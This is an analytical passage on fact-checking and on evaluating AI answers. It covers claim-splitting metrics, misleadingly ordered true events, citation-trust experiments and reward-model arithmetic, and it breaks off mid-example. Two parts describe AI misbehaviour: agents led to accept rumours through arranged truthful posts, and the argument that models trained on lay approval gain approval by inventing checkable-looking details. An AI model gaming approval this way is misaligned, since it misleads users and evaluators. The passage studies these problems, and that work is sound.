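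Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement among fact-checkers does not show that they are right, because they could agree through shared political bias. He also accused her of ignoring how verifiable facts differ from predictions and disputed claims about causes.

Goldman's formula for the agreement of experts supports Uscinski on the first point, because it gives little weight to verdicts that aren't independent. Fact-checkers can easily check the minister's figure of 300,000 independently, since each can open the official table, but two of them might call the same economists about the causal claim. Fact-checkers also don't publish everything they investigate. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that Full Fact may drop inconclusive work, so published checks lean toward definitive cases, where agreement should be highest. But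 Uscinski's argument shows only that bias could explain the agreement, and his objections about causes and forecasts mostly don't apply to fact-checks of simple figures and quotations.

The New Republic's opinion article *How Political Fact-Checkers Distort the Truth* describes fact-checks that went beyond verifying figures. Senator Bernie Sanders said that three people own more wealth than the bottom half of America. The Washington Post's fact-checker, Glenn Kessler, confirmed the numbers but called the comparison "not especially meaningful" because the bottom half has essentially no wealth. When Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed trade policy for job losses, the Associated Press responded that economists mostly blamed automation. The article objects that some economists vehemently disagree.

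Kessler gave a reason that readers could assess for themselves, that a person with no wealth has more than a group whose debts exceed its savings, but the Associated Press reported the state of opinion in a field, which few readers could judge. Both cases come from a writer who considers Kessler a centrist columnist in disguise, so they illustrate the complaint but don't show how often such checks occur.

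Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, accept that critics have identified real problems with fact-checking, but look for ways to keep the practice. They group the problems into the objectivity of verdicts, "truth regimes" (the accepted ways of deciding what counts as true) and causal relations. Their remedies are rigor, presentation and engagement with the audience, provided that fact-checkers openly acknowledge the subjective parts of their work. For the minister's sentence, this would presumably mean publishing the verdict on the figure with a note that the verdict on the cause rests on judgment, which would show readers the disagreement but not settle it.

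### Leaving the argument to the reader

Some fact-checkers might respond to these objections by rating only the figures. Anyone who disputes such a rating can check the same table. Full Fact links to primary sources where it can, aims for at least two sources for a central claim, and has a second researcher review every article. These habits protect both readers and the fact-checker, and they protect readers best when the evidence is a number or a document. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's use of independent fact-checkers in the United States, calling them too politically biased in the claims they chose. Fact-checkers who rated politicians' reasoning would also be accused of bias in their verdicts, and they would have less evidence to defend those verdicts.

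Full Fact's volunteers agreed more when only quantities counted as claims, which offers some support for this approach. But they were spotting claims, not rating them, and part of the improvement may come from the narrow version leaving out two categories altogether. There is also a democratic argument that voters have to weigh whether a tax cut was worth its cost, and journalists have no special authority to do it for them.

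Full Fact says it also checks the assumption underlying a claim, because people can use correct information to make a misleading point. In the minister's case, the assumption is that employment would not have grown without the tax cut. A fact-checker who checked only the statistic would rate as "correct" a sentence meant mainly to claim credit for the growth, and the minister could cite that rating while repeating the unsupported argument.

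The opposite mistake is also possible. If the true increase had been 290,000 and the minister had misremembered it, a strict fact-checker would rate the figure false, even though the error would barely affect the case for the tax cut.

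## Scoring an answer one claim at a time

A fact-checker can take the minister's sentence apart by hand, but nobody can do that for the thousands of long answers that developers use to compare AI models. Researchers have automated the job by scoring atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, describe the usual method in three steps:

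1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. A program searches for evidence on each claim, in a collection of documents or on the web.
3. A language model marks each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence.

The score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. For example, "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" can be split into three claims, about the founder, the year and the place. If the place were wrong, the sentence would score two out of three, and a reader could see which part to correct.

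### From FActScore to VeriScore

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and used it to check AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which used Google Search and covered more subjects. It also added steps to clarify vague references and discard irrelevant claims.

According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), both methods assume that everything in a text can be verified. SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It also split one passage into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so a single fact could count several times.

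Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims. They define these as claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time, place and so on that identify it in the real world. VeriScore ignores opinions, fiction and advice, much as Full Fact's tools discard predictions. If C is the set of verifiable claims in an answer and S is the number that the search results support, then

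precision P = S / |C|

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here K is the median number of claims in the models' answers to that type of question. Without recall, a model could score 100% by stating one safe fact. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 0 if the search supports none of the claims.

An "unsupported" claim isn't necessarily false. When people checked 320 extracted claims against search results, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for only 2.8%, and no clear answer for the rest. Song and colleagues therefore merged the contradicted and unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category. One claim in that category was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched extensively and found nothing for or against it.

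The method is still in use. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore with GPT-5 to evaluate smaller models. To prepare training data, they also used it to score each step of a model's reasoning by the share of its claims that a search supported. They labeled high-scoring steps reliable and had GPT-5 rewrite the answers to rely on them.

After this training, the average F1 score of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 67.5% to 73.1%, and its answers became 61% shorter. Luo and colleagues also report better results on GPQA, so the training doesn't seem to have harmed the models' reasoning in general. But a step that draws the wrong conclusion from three true facts could still get the label "reliable", because the label depends on the facts.

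### Nine supported facts and one bad conclusion

Suppose the chatbot that advised the 72-year-old smoker with pain in his side gives him nine facts about kidney stones, all supported by a search, and then concludes, "So you can safely wait at home." The conclusion is dangerous because a leaking aorta can cause the same pain.

If the program counts the conclusion as a claim and finds no support for it, the answer scores 9/10, or 90%. But VeriScore leaves out advice, and if it filters out the conclusion as advice, the answer scores 9/9, or 100%.

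Suppose a second chatbot tells him to go to hospital at once. It also gives nine facts but gets one wrong, such as how often kidney stones return. The table compares the answers, with K set at 9.

| Answer | Claims counted | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at home, conclusion counted | 10 | 9 | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Wait at home, conclusion filtered out | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
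| Go to hospital, conclusion filtered out | 9 | 8 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The dangerous answer scores higher than the useful one whether or not the program keeps its conclusion as a claim. If the program does keep it, a careful search might find a warning about older smokers that contradicts it, but the answer would then lose only one point in ten.

One remedy is to give important claims more weight. *VetScore* (2026), for example, weights claims in veterinary answers by risk. If the smoker's conclusion counted as much as the nine facts together, the first answer would score 50%, but choosing that weight would take trained judgment.

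### What splitting removes

Splitting can also remove the connection between claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that a 1968 karate championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a leading martial artist. A program could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without finding evidence that the victory strengthened the reputation.

This isn't usually because the program misreads the text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check in which 409 of 410 extracted claims were faithful to the original answer. But even when each claim is faithful, the list can leave out the word that connected them in the answer.

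But if the sentence is left whole, a page about Norris's victory might be enough for all of it to pass. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers tended to accept claims with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether evaluators notice when a text states true facts but misrepresents how they relate. In their example, Mike is violent toward Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A misleading version includes only events that happened but puts the outing before the violence, so that Amy seems to have provoked it.

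The MontageLie benchmark has 1,303 items, 637 from book summaries and 666 from recaps of television series. For each item, GPT-4o-mini split a correct summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones.

The researchers measured the shuffling by the share of pairs of events in the wrong order. With three events there are three pairs. Moving the outing to the front reverses two of them, for a shuffle degree of 2/3. The four difficulty levels have different ranges:

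- easy: 0.80 to 0.90
- medium: 0.55 to 0.65
- hard: 0.30 to 0.40
- extreme: 0.05 to 0.15

The hardest texts are therefore the ones closest to the true order. Two people, one of them a team member, checked 200 of the misleading texts. At each level, they judged that at least 96% differed in meaning from the correct summary and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

Each evaluator received the source and scored how well a summary matched it. The results are AUC-ROC values, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen misleading one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100.

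| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore, which checks sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

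FActScore was close to chance at every level because it gave nearly all the texts high scores. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text, which is good evidence that splitting the text hid the problem. But the best average among existing evaluators, 64.23, is still poor.

DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own attempt to improve on this. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts, and checks both kinds against the source. It then compares the order of the supported events in the source with their order in the summary. The score is

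α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E is the share of events that the source supports, S_D is the same for descriptive facts, and S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree.

Suppose a summary has eight events and two descriptive facts, all true. If the shuffle degree is 0.6, DoveScore gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 52%, whereas a count of supported claims gives 100%. If the summary only swaps two neighboring events, it reverses one pair out of 28 and scores about 97%, though that swap could be the one that shifts the blame to Amy. A summary in the right order with one false event would score 90%, even if the event were trivial.

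This may partly explain why DoveScore did worst on the extreme level, where it scored below Qwen3-32B. On average, it beat GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text by only one point, though it beat the other methods that split texts by more than eight.

MontageLie uses stories and summaries, not expert answers. Expert answers also depend on relations it doesn't test, beyond the order of events, such as whether a rule applies to a case or one symptom outweighs another. The evaluators were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be much better at noticing a changed order. The FActScore result should depend less on the model, because a better one would still find that each event happened.

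### Truthful posts and unsupported rumors

Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave 14 models sets of truthful social media posts about six real events, such as the 2015 attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo. The researchers had arranged each set to suggest one of 1,090 rumors that the posts did not establish. Twelve of the models accepted the suggested rumor more than 65% of the time.

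In one case, posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet near the start of the Charlie Hebdo attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, though the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. In another case, a model took a count of 13 people at a siege in Sydney to be the number of hostages.

Extra review helped little. Across groups of models, a majority vote among five runs accepted 60% to 75% of the rumors. Another model that could read both the posts and the five reports accepted 58% to 70%. The five reports relied on the same posts, so by Goldman's reasoning their agreement added little evidence. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, were smaller or older than today's strongest systems, so the rates may not apply to those systems.

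Hu and colleagues then built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the conclusion. For instance, reports of delayed flights and crowded terminals don't establish that an airport has closed, but an official notice of the closure does. Four models received the monitor's warnings and the option to answer "uncertain". Their decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, counting either "false" or "uncertain" as correct for a rumor.

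However, the monitor can't combine posts. In one of the two settings, it found direct support for 6.3% of the rumors and only 38.8% of the true claims that the researchers had presented in the same way. Many expert conclusions are like the true claims for which it found no direct support, since a diagnosis usually follows from several findings, none of which establishes it alone.

### Correct verdicts and expert reasons

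A checker can also reach the right verdict on a claim for different reasons than an expert would. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B for verdicts and explanations on 84 false health claims that misrepresent the real studies they cite. They then compared the explanations with expert reviews.

By the researchers' count, Qwen3-32B missed the right verdict on fewer claims than any other model, but its reasons matched an expert's for only 15.5% of the 84 claims, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3-32B's lead in verdicts is small and depends on the measure. When the models received the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 marked 74.6% of the claims incorrect on average over three runs, and Qwen3-32B marked 73.4%.

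After further checks, Ghafoor and colleagues accepted 80% to 87% of each model's lines of reasoning as either matching an expert's or valid in another way, so the gap in reasons doesn't mean that most of the reasoning that didn't match an expert's was bad. Those checks relied partly on one researcher and on the same three models acting as judges.

All the claims were false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored perfectly. GPT-5 marked more claims incorrect without the study (84.9%) than with its full text. The published reviews may have been in its training data, or it may have tended to reject the claims regardless. Either way, a good verdict score is weak evidence that a model identified how the claim differs from the study.

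### Fabrication and the links between claims

Claim-by-claim scoring is most useful for finding invented or unsupported statements when there is too much text for people to read. *MiroEval* (2026) used claim counts to compare research agents, which are AI systems that search many sources and write a report. OpenAI's agent made 3,335 correct claims, 170 wrong ones and 496 that the evaluators couldn't verify. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the citation accuracy of such agents ranged from 40% to 80%. A reader who knows which claims lack support can check those first.

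Rajendhran and colleagues estimate that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, to score a 14-sentence answer. They trained a small model to extract and verify claims in one pass, which took less than a sixth of the time and gave similar scores.

The same counts are a poor guide to the quality of the whole report. *MiroEval* found that a system could be among the best at synthesis (how well a report brings its material together) and among the worst at factual accuracy. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes reports that support each claim with a source but present mixed evidence as decisive.

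Evaluators could also score the relations between claims, which should work when a source states the relation. For example, a history book gives the order of events, and a paper reports whether it found a cause or only a correlation. But expert answers often depend on relations that no source states, such as whether a general fact about kidney stones applies to a particular smoker. Ten claims also form 45 pairs, most of which don't matter.

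*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that adding one feature, such as the order of events, still leaves an answer as a flat list of facts. It proposes structured rubrics, organized lists of what a good answer should contain. The results from MedThink-Bench suggest that this can work in medicine if experts write the lists. A physician's list for the smoker would include ruling out an aneurysm, and a simple program could detect that the chatbot's reply never mentions one.

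## How verified details change trust in the whole answer

Readers usually check some of an answer's facts to decide whether to rely on its conclusion. Correct facts can be a good reason to trust the reasoning more, but how good a reason depends on how the answer was produced. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to work out how much the correct facts should count.

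### What five correct facts are worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that an answer's reasoning is sound, checks five of its facts and finds them all correct. If S means that the reasoning is sound and F means that the five facts check out, the new probability is

P(S | F) = P(S) × P(F | S) / (P(S) × P(F | S) + P(not S) × P(F | not S))

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that an answer's reasoning is sound, and that five facts would all check out 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. If all five check out, the reader's trust should rise to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.24), or 73%. If they would all check out only 30% of the time when the reasoning was unsound, trust should rise to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.09), or 88%.

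These percentages are illustrative, but with any percentages the gain depends on how much more likely correct facts are when the reasoning is sound than when it is not. Here they are 1.19 times as likely in one case and 3.17 times in the other. Goldman's formula for agreement between experts works the same way.

| | Facts check out 80% of the time when reasoning is unsound | Facts check out 30% of the time when reasoning is unsound |
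|---|---|---|
| Trust before checking | 70% | 70% |
| Trust if all five facts are correct | 73% | 88% |
| Trust if at least one is wrong | 37% | 14% |

In the 80% case, finding no error raises trust by less than 4 points, while finding a single error lowers it by 33. Checking facts in such an answer can therefore give a reader good reason to reject it, but little reason to accept its reasoning.

The reader also needs the facts to be right. The chance that the reasoning is sound and all five facts are correct is 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% before the checks and 73% afterwards. About half of this gain comes from ruling out factual mistakes, which is useful even if the checks provide no evidence about the reasoning.

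Checking more facts helps most when the facts are independent of each other. In the 80% case, a second batch of five correct facts, independent of the first, would raise trust from 73% to 77%. Facts from the same page tend to be right or wrong together, so the real gain would usually be smaller.

### Facts copied from a retrieved page

A language model that answers from memory tends to invent details on topics it knows little about, and it may well reason badly about those topics too. A reader can therefore take a wrong date as a sign that the model doesn't know the topic well, and several correct dates as some evidence that it does.

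Many chatbots now search for documents first and write their answers from what they find. A figure copied from a correct official page will be correct whether or not the model understands what follows from it. Retrieval therefore raises the chance that the facts check out even when the reasoning is unsound. If that chance reaches 95%, the same as for sound reasoning, five successful checks leave the reader's confidence in the reasoning at 70%, where it started. Misgrounded citations in legal research tools are one result of combining real sources with poor judgment about what they support. Correct facts are still better for readers than wrong ones, but readers can infer less about the reasoning from them.

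Some correct details are better evidence of a careful reply than others. The chatbot in the paracetamol example could give the 4 g maximum correctly without considering the person's weight. Suppose it had instead mentioned the 2 g limit for adults under 50 kg, and that 60% of careful replies to a 42 kg person would do so, compared with 5% of careless ones. The mention would then be 12 times as likely from a careful reply, and a reader who was 70% confident that the reply was careful should become 97% confident. But recognizing that the 2 g limit is better evidence requires some idea of what a careful reply would consider, which is part of what the reader lacks.

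The same reasoning applies to citations that nobody opens. Their presence is evidence of a good answer only if good answers have them more often than bad ones. If a chatbot attaches links to every reply, the presence of links is not evidence that a reply is good.

### Valid, random and broken citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. Their 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the team shortened them to at most three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some got valid citations, taken from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

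Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could be chance. In a model that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving a net advantage of about 0.13 over no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but an advantage this small could be chance.

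The 0.27-point drop in trust for random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a small number, and participants saw its web address only when they moved the mouse over it. Until then, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. When they did so with random citations, average trust was 7.55, about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. A drop of 0.6 on a tenth of the answers lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points, so most of the 0.27 must have another cause. The people who got random citations may have happened to be less trusting. The statistical model treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people, which makes such chance differences look more significant than they are.

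Even the figure of 193 overstates how much participants checked, because seeing a web address involves much less checking than reading the page. Participants who looked at addresses also reported lower trust, but the experiment can't show whether suspicion led them to look or looking made them suspicious. Seeing a random link didn't noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read summaries from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable and complete they were, among other qualities. Adding reference links raised trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. This is stronger evidence than Ding's because it compares ratings by the same people. It also fits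 the suspicion that participants in the smaller study couldn't tell random citations from valid ones. Links raised trust more among people with less education.

In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 participants briefly tried *CoSLR*, a system that helps researchers review the scientific literature. Afterward, 22 of them said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing to do so.

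### How the public and researchers vote

People's choices between two answers also show what they value, and developers can use those choices to train models. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 12,000 votes from a public website where users compared two anonymous chatbots with web search. They used the same kind of formula as a reward model, adding terms for features such as length and the number of citations. Longer answers and those with more citations won more often.

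To test whether citation quality mattered, the team had a language model examine about 800 conversations. It split each response into claims and labeled the cited page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One extra unit of either kind, on the study's normalized scale, gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning against an otherwise equal answer. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

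The irrelevant citations included pages on loosely related topics and pages from which the model had drawn a conclusion that went slightly beyond the text. Voters thus rewarded some links that supported the facts behind a claim but not the claim itself. However, the analysis shows only correlations, and an answer that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds. Voters may have liked such an answer for its content rather than its citations.

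Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *SciArena*, where researchers voted on answers to scientific questions. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had a coefficient of −0.154. The total number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039. An answer with one extra unit of irrelevant or contradicting citations would win about 46% of the time.

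The most obvious explanation is that the voters had more training. The platform's initial votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of instruction. Someone who knows a field can often tell, without opening a cited paper, that it isn't about the claim it's cited for, especially when the citation shows an author and a year.

SciArena gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed most formatting, so neither answer could win by having better sources or looking tidier. Search Arena's models did their own searches, and their answers could differ in many more ways. People may also expect different things from citations in a literature review than in a travel recommendation.

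The results don't show which of these explanations is right, because no group of lay people voted on SciArena's answers. The researchers may not have been reacting to the citations. A model that misuses a source probably also summarizes it worse, and an expert could reject the summary without looking at the source. Another complication is that Zhao and colleagues combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, which Miroyan and colleagues kept separate.

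Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 of SciArena's votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They measured the number of citations in an answer separately from their diversity, which depends on how many sources the answer cites and how evenly it cites them. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity score of 2. If it cites one of them five times and the others once each, it has twice as many citations but a score of about 1.55.

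Answers whose citations were one standard deviation more diverse were 1.8 percentage points more likely to win. Answers with more citations overall were 3.5 points less likely to win. Zhao and colleagues found that citation count had a slightly positive effect. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues compared answers with similar diversity, length and content. Citing the same source many times seems to have put researchers off. The analysis didn't measure whether the citations supported the claims.

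Hou and colleagues also tested four language models as judges, without access to the cited sources. When the researchers put wrong publication years in an answer's reference list or shuffled the words in the titles, all four judges became 6 to 20 percentage points less likely to prefer the answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each link led to the wrong paper, made a difference of only 2 to 4 points, which was significant for two judges. The judges couldn't open the links, so they had little chance of noticing the swap.

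### Experts who didn't check the citations

Experts don't always check citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience judged a system's answers about their own papers. They compared numbers, figures and equations with the papers, and all ten pointed out misinterpretations of the content. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Another noticed a faulty citation because it had mistakes in the expert's own name.

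The experts then worked through a list of questions about possible errors, and more of them found invented citation details. The paper's table puts the number at eight, but its text names five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts hadn't known that language models often invent citations, and that they lacked time to check them.

These experts found errors of interpretation that a search engine would hardly reveal, but missed errors that anyone could have found by looking up a reference. One expert asked how a diffractive optic, a type of lens, is made and received a description of its properties and uses. The expert said, "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked." A reader could have confirmed every statement in that answer without learning anything about how to make the lens.

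The study was small. The system used an older, fairly small model, so newer systems may make different errors. The experts also had an unusual advantage in judging answers about their own papers.

### Trivial details and the halo effect

In 1989, Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus published experiments in which people acting as jurors read a summary of a criminal trial. The researchers varied how much detail the eyewitnesses gave, including details that had nothing to do with the culprit. For example, a witness might name the snacks someone bought or mention only "a few store items". Such details influenced judgments of guilt, especially when a witness for the other side admitted to not remembering them.

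The jurors' reasoning seemed plausible. They tended to infer that a witness who remembered small details had paid more attention and remembered the culprit better. In terms of Bayes' rule, they assumed that a witness who is right about the face is more likely to recall such details than one who is wrong.

Gary Wells and Michael Leippe had already tested this assumption in 1981 by staging thefts in front of unsuspecting people. Witnesses who picked the real thief from a set of photographs tended to remember fewer details of the surroundings than witnesses who picked an innocent person, perhaps because they had been looking at the thief. Remembering these details correctly was therefore slight evidence against the identification. Mock jurors were less inclined to believe accurate witnesses when a cross-examiner asked about such details.

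Someone evaluating a specialized answer can make a similar mistake, but correct details may never be a sign of worse reasoning in the answer. A human witness has limited attention, while a chatbot that includes more facts doesn't necessarily reason less carefully.

The halo effect is a broader version of the same tendency, in which people rate an unexamined quality higher because another quality is good. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate qualities were too closely correlated. For example, ratings of physique correlated at about 0.3 with ratings of intelligence.

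In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, although these were the same in both. They generally didn't realize that liking him had affected their other ratings.

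A reader who confirms a citation and then finds the argument more convincing may be showing a halo effect. But some of the increase could be justified, because answers with careful citations may also have better reasoning on average. The increase alone therefore doesn't prove a mistake. In the example, a reader whose trust rises from 70% to 85% trusts too much if the justified level is 73%, and slightly too little if it is 88%.

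### Confirming one part and then rating another

The citation experiments vary whether an answer has citations and whether they are valid, but participants were free to ignore the citations, and most did. The results therefore show how people respond to the appearance of support, but not how much more they would trust an answer's reasoning after confirming one of its facts.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) comes closer to this question. Participants used automatic checks and manual tools to check claims in articles about data. On claims that the data could settle, they nearly always agreed with the researchers' verdicts. Most of their misjudgments involved a single claim that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, based on the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating on IMDb, a film website. The statistic doesn't support this conclusion, since the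 people who choose to watch and rate dramas may already like them.

The automatic checker was little help with such judgments. It called only one of 79 claims unverifiable, and never the one the researchers had put in that category. The study had no comparison group that saw the same conclusion without the true statistic, so it can't show that confirming the statistic made the conclusion more believable. The participants may just have been poor at judging conclusions of that kind.

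People also rely on checks that someone else has made. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course with AI-generated study materials, students treated the label "expert-verified" as a substitute for checking. This was reasonable because the label referred to a tutor they knew, who had done the work. But a label can stay in place after the checks have become superficial. The study recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when. Such a record would also help show whether the check covered the reasoning as well as the facts, since a tutor who has looked up every date hasn't necessarily examined the argument.

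An experiment could measure how much confirming facts adds to trust in the reasoning. Researchers would write pairs of answers with the same correct facts, one with sound reasoning and one with a planted flaw. They would ask a random half of the participants to look up three of the facts, and have the others spend the same amount of time rereading the answer. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the conclusion follows, and the researchers would compare the two groups' estimates.

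To decide whether that addition is too large, the researchers would also need to know how often facts check out in real answers with sound reasoning and in those with unsound reasoning. They could have specialists grade the reasoning in a large sample of answers from one system while other people checked the facts. The result would apply only to that system, because a version with better retrieval would produce correct facts more often.

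Checking could also lower trust for good reason. For example, someone who opens the paracetamol label to confirm the 4 g maximum might notice the warning about malnutrition. The experiment would therefore have to record whether participants opened the source, not just whether they found the fact.

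## The argument that lay approval rewards checkable detail over sound reasoning

People who find an answer's facts in order tend to trust the rest of it more, and developers train models on people's ratings. This leads to an argument against relying on lay ratings:

1. Lay evaluators check mainly the parts of an answer that a lookup can settle.
2. Specialized answers are often right or wrong in other parts, such as an inference step or an omission.
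3. Mistakes in those other parts seldom show up as false facts.
4. Lay approval therefore depends mostly on the checkable parts.
5. Training on approval strengthens whatever evaluators approve.

Conclusion: such training can give a model better facts and more persuasive answers without improving its reasoning.

The conclusion is only that this can happen. A model's reasoning may still improve for other reasons, such as also training on problems with known answers.

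### How well the steps hold up

Lay evaluators probably check even less than the argument assumes. There is good evidence that they rarely do more than look up facts, but much less evidence that they do even that. In the experiments on citations, few participants looked at the links, and broken links raised trust as much as valid ones. If evaluators approve of answers because the details look checkable, a model can earn approval by making details up, and training on that approval may not even make its answers more factually accurate.

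Many questions are also mostly factual. Someone who asks for a drug's maximum dose or the name of a function needs the right fact, so a model that learns to supply it has improved in the way that matters. The argument is about harder questions, where there is good evidence that mistakes often lie in something other than the facts. For example, physicians found flaws in more than a third of GPT-4V's explanations for correct answers. But researchers chose those questions to be difficult, so the results don't show what share of everyday specialized questions depends on reasoning.

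The argument's least supported claim is that reasoning errors seldom show up as false facts. Bad reasoning often leads to a false number or a failed prediction that anyone may be able to notice, such as an integral that gives an area of 0 under a curve that never touches zero, or a program that crashes. This objection is strong in mathematics and software, where evaluators can see the result while judging the answer. It is weaker in medicine and law, where a paid rater never learns what happened to the patient or the appeal.

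Evaluators who don't know the field can still reject an argument that contradicts itself, and sound arguments contradict themselves less often than unsound ones. The fourth step is therefore too strong if it means that approval depends on facts alone. Lay approval carries some information about reasoning, although a model can learn to be consistent without learning to be right.

### What a reward model would learn from such ratings

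A reward model turns evaluators' choices into points, so even a small preference for sound reasoning raises an answer's score. Suppose lay evaluators pick the answer with better facts 80% of the time when two answers differ only in their facts, and the one with sounder reasoning 52% of the time when they differ only in their reasoning. In the usual formula, a winning chance of p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) points. Better facts are then worth ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 points and sounder reasoning 0.08, about 17 times less. An answer with better facts but worse reasoning would beat one with worse facts but better reasoning 79% of the time.

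Developers don't rely on lay ratings alone. Nvidia required degrees for its science questions, and programs can check many answers in mathematics and code. Suppose specialists make a tenth of the choices and pick the sounder reasoning 80% of the time. The combined rate rises from 52% to 54.8%, and sounder reasoning is then worth 0.19 points. If specialists make half of the choices, the rate is 66% and sounder reasoning is worth 0.66 points, about half as much as better facts. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a small share of expert ratings may not change the balance much. Specialists also miss errors, as the experiments on peer review showed.

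Sounder reasoning earns points in every case, so training would still push the model slightly toward it unless improving the facts made the reasoning worse.

### Paying for the task that can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. They discuss proposals to pay teachers based on students' test scores, which opponents argued would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favor of the basic skills on the tests.

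Another of their examples is a home contractor, illustrated here with invented numbers. A builder is willing to work 10 hours a week on a kitchen for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides the time between speed and care. The homeowner can measure whether he is on schedule but not how much care he takes. The week's work is worth $4 × hours spent on speed × hours spent on care, so five hours of each are worth $100.

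Now the homeowner adds a bonus of $3 for each hour's worth of measured progress. The builder stops taking care, because every hour he spends on it costs him $3 in lost bonus. He may also work longer, up to 13 hours if the 11th hour is as unpleasant to him as losing $1, the 12th as losing $2 and the 13th as losing $3. He spends every hour on speed, so the work is worth nothing.

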